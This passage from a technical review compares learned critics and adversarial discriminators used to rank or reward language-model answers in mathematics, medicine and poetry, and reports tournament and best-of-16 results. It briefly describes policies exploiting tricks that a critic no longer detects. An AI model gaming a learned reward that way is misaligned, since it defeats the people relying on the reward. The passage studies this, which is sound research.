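An earlier paper, *Inverse-RLignment* (2024), got better results from ranking with a fixed discriminator learned from demonstrations. The discriminator matched or outperformed a reward model trained on human preferences.

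Cai and colleagues' critic is a closer match to the robotics question because it was trained adversarially. One language model serves as both policy and critic. As critic, it is given an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, and must pick the expert's or declare a tie. After training, Cai and colleagues used the critic to run a knockout tournament between 16 of the policy's answers, with four votes per match.

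The table gives accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, and the share of poems that GPT-5 preferred to a human expert's.

| Model size (parameters) | Maths, one answer | Maths, tournament winner | Poetry, one answer | Poetry, tournament winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 41.6% | 53.6% | 7.8% | 8.2% |
| 3 billion | 47.5% | 57.9% | 17.2% | 21.9% |
| 7 billion | 57.8% | 68.4% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

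The tournament added 10 to 12 percentage points in mathematics but did little for poetry. The gain in mathematics is good evidence that the critic still held useful information when training stopped. Part of that gain may come from having 16 attempts, since taking the most common answer often helps too. Comparing the tournament with taking the most common answer would show how much the critic adds.

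### Rankings that rely on correct answers

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report the most extensive ranking results. They trained a critic alongside a policy on mathematical, medical and general knowledge questions, then used it to choose the best of 16 worked solutions. This beat a random choice in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, came with a policy that had trained badly, and it raised accuracy to only 55.7%. Training the same model to copy the expert solutions gave 70.1%.

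The critic could also rank answers from a model it hadn't trained with. Critics based on two other models improved the choice among answers from Qwen2.5-7B in all 18 combinations tested, by 1.9 to 13.0 points. In four of these, the critic trained on medical questions and tested on another subject has exactly the same gain as the critic trained on that subject, which may be a copying error. Even without those four, the results are good evidence that a learned reward can rank another model's answers, but they aren't evidence that a new policy could safely train on it.

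But their critic counts a policy's solution as a positive example if its final answer agrees with the expert's, so it doesn't learn to tell the expert from the policy. The negative examples are solutions that disagree, plus expert solutions with deliberate errors added. If the expert is right, agreeing with the expert means being correct, so these labels resemble the success signal in DrS. Even when the policy becomes perfect, the critic still has the corrupted expert solutions as negative examples.

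Fanconi and colleagues went back to the usual expert-or-policy labels in a test on school mathematics problems with a smaller model. With these labels, ranking gained 4 points, and the correlation between reward and correctness was 0.18. With the agreement labels, the gain was 8 points and the correlation was 0.47. Adding corrupted solutions raised the gain to as much as 18 points and the correlation to 0.54. An ordinary discriminator was therefore somewhat useful for ranking, but most of the benefit came from the better labels.

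They also used the reward to find mistakes. They inserted one error into a correct solution and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With their best critic for this test, the drop was within one token of the error 66% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. The inserted errors were changed numbers and swapped arithmetic signs, much like the errors used in training, so the critic might do worse on other kinds of mistakes.

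Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AIRL-S*, use AIRL's discriminator to score each step of a solution. They then reuse the score to choose between finished solutions or to decide which partial solutions to continue. They report that the score worked better than rewards trained on step-by-step labels, including on answers from other models. Here too, training relies partly on correctness, because the "expert" solutions are ones that reached the right answer, and the policy also receives a reward for being right.

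As written, their score is AIRL's full training reward, f − log π, where π is the policy trained alongside the discriminator. Anyone who uses it to score another model's answers has to either keep that old policy to compute log π or use f alone.

### What a late discriminator might still know

Bou and colleagues' work on multiplication gives some reason to think a late discriminator can be more useful than the one-half result suggests. They trained a model to multiply four-digit numbers using only a judge that learned to tell correct reference answers from the model's. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the model reached 94.9% accuracy, about the same as when trained with an exact checker. By then the judge's accuracy at telling the two sources apart was close to 50%, but it still gave lower scores to answers that were further from the truth.

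An ideal judge would show the same pattern. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time and each question has one correct answer, which the reference always gives. The ideal D is then 1/(1 + 0.95), or 0.513, for the correct answer and 0 for every wrong answer that the model still gives. The judge accepts every reference answer and rejects only the model's errors, so it identifies the source correctly 52.5% of the time. Yet its score perfectly separates right from wrong among the answers that the reference and the model give. A few remaining errors are enough to keep the reward informative, although wrong answers that the model has stopped giving may get arbitrary scores.

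Open-ended writing has no single correct answer to keep the score steady. Cai and colleagues warn that their critic may rate very different answers as best at different points in training, so when it is frozen could matter a lot. They draw half of the critic's training examples from a store of all past answers. Without that store, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic no longer detected, and the critic eventually labeled every comparison a tie.

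In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) made a similar change to Ye and colleagues' method, replacing half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier students. The students improved by 1 to 2 percentage points, and the discriminator's accuracy on current answers fell below chance once instead of six times. They used the discriminator only for the student trained alongside it, though it would be a natural one to freeze.

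Bou and colleagues also stored old answers when they trained a model to write abstracts for grant proposals. The judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, while its accuracy on old ones stayed high. So it seems to have kept its ability to detect earlier tricks, which a frozen reward would need. Even so, they suggest discarding the judge after training.

Keeping old answers in the discriminator's training data only helps if they include the kinds of answers it will need to judge. Damani and colleagues combine their discriminator with a correctness checker and train it only on answers that pass the check. Anyone who reused that discriminator would have to keep the checker too, since the discriminator hasn't been trained to reject wrong answers.
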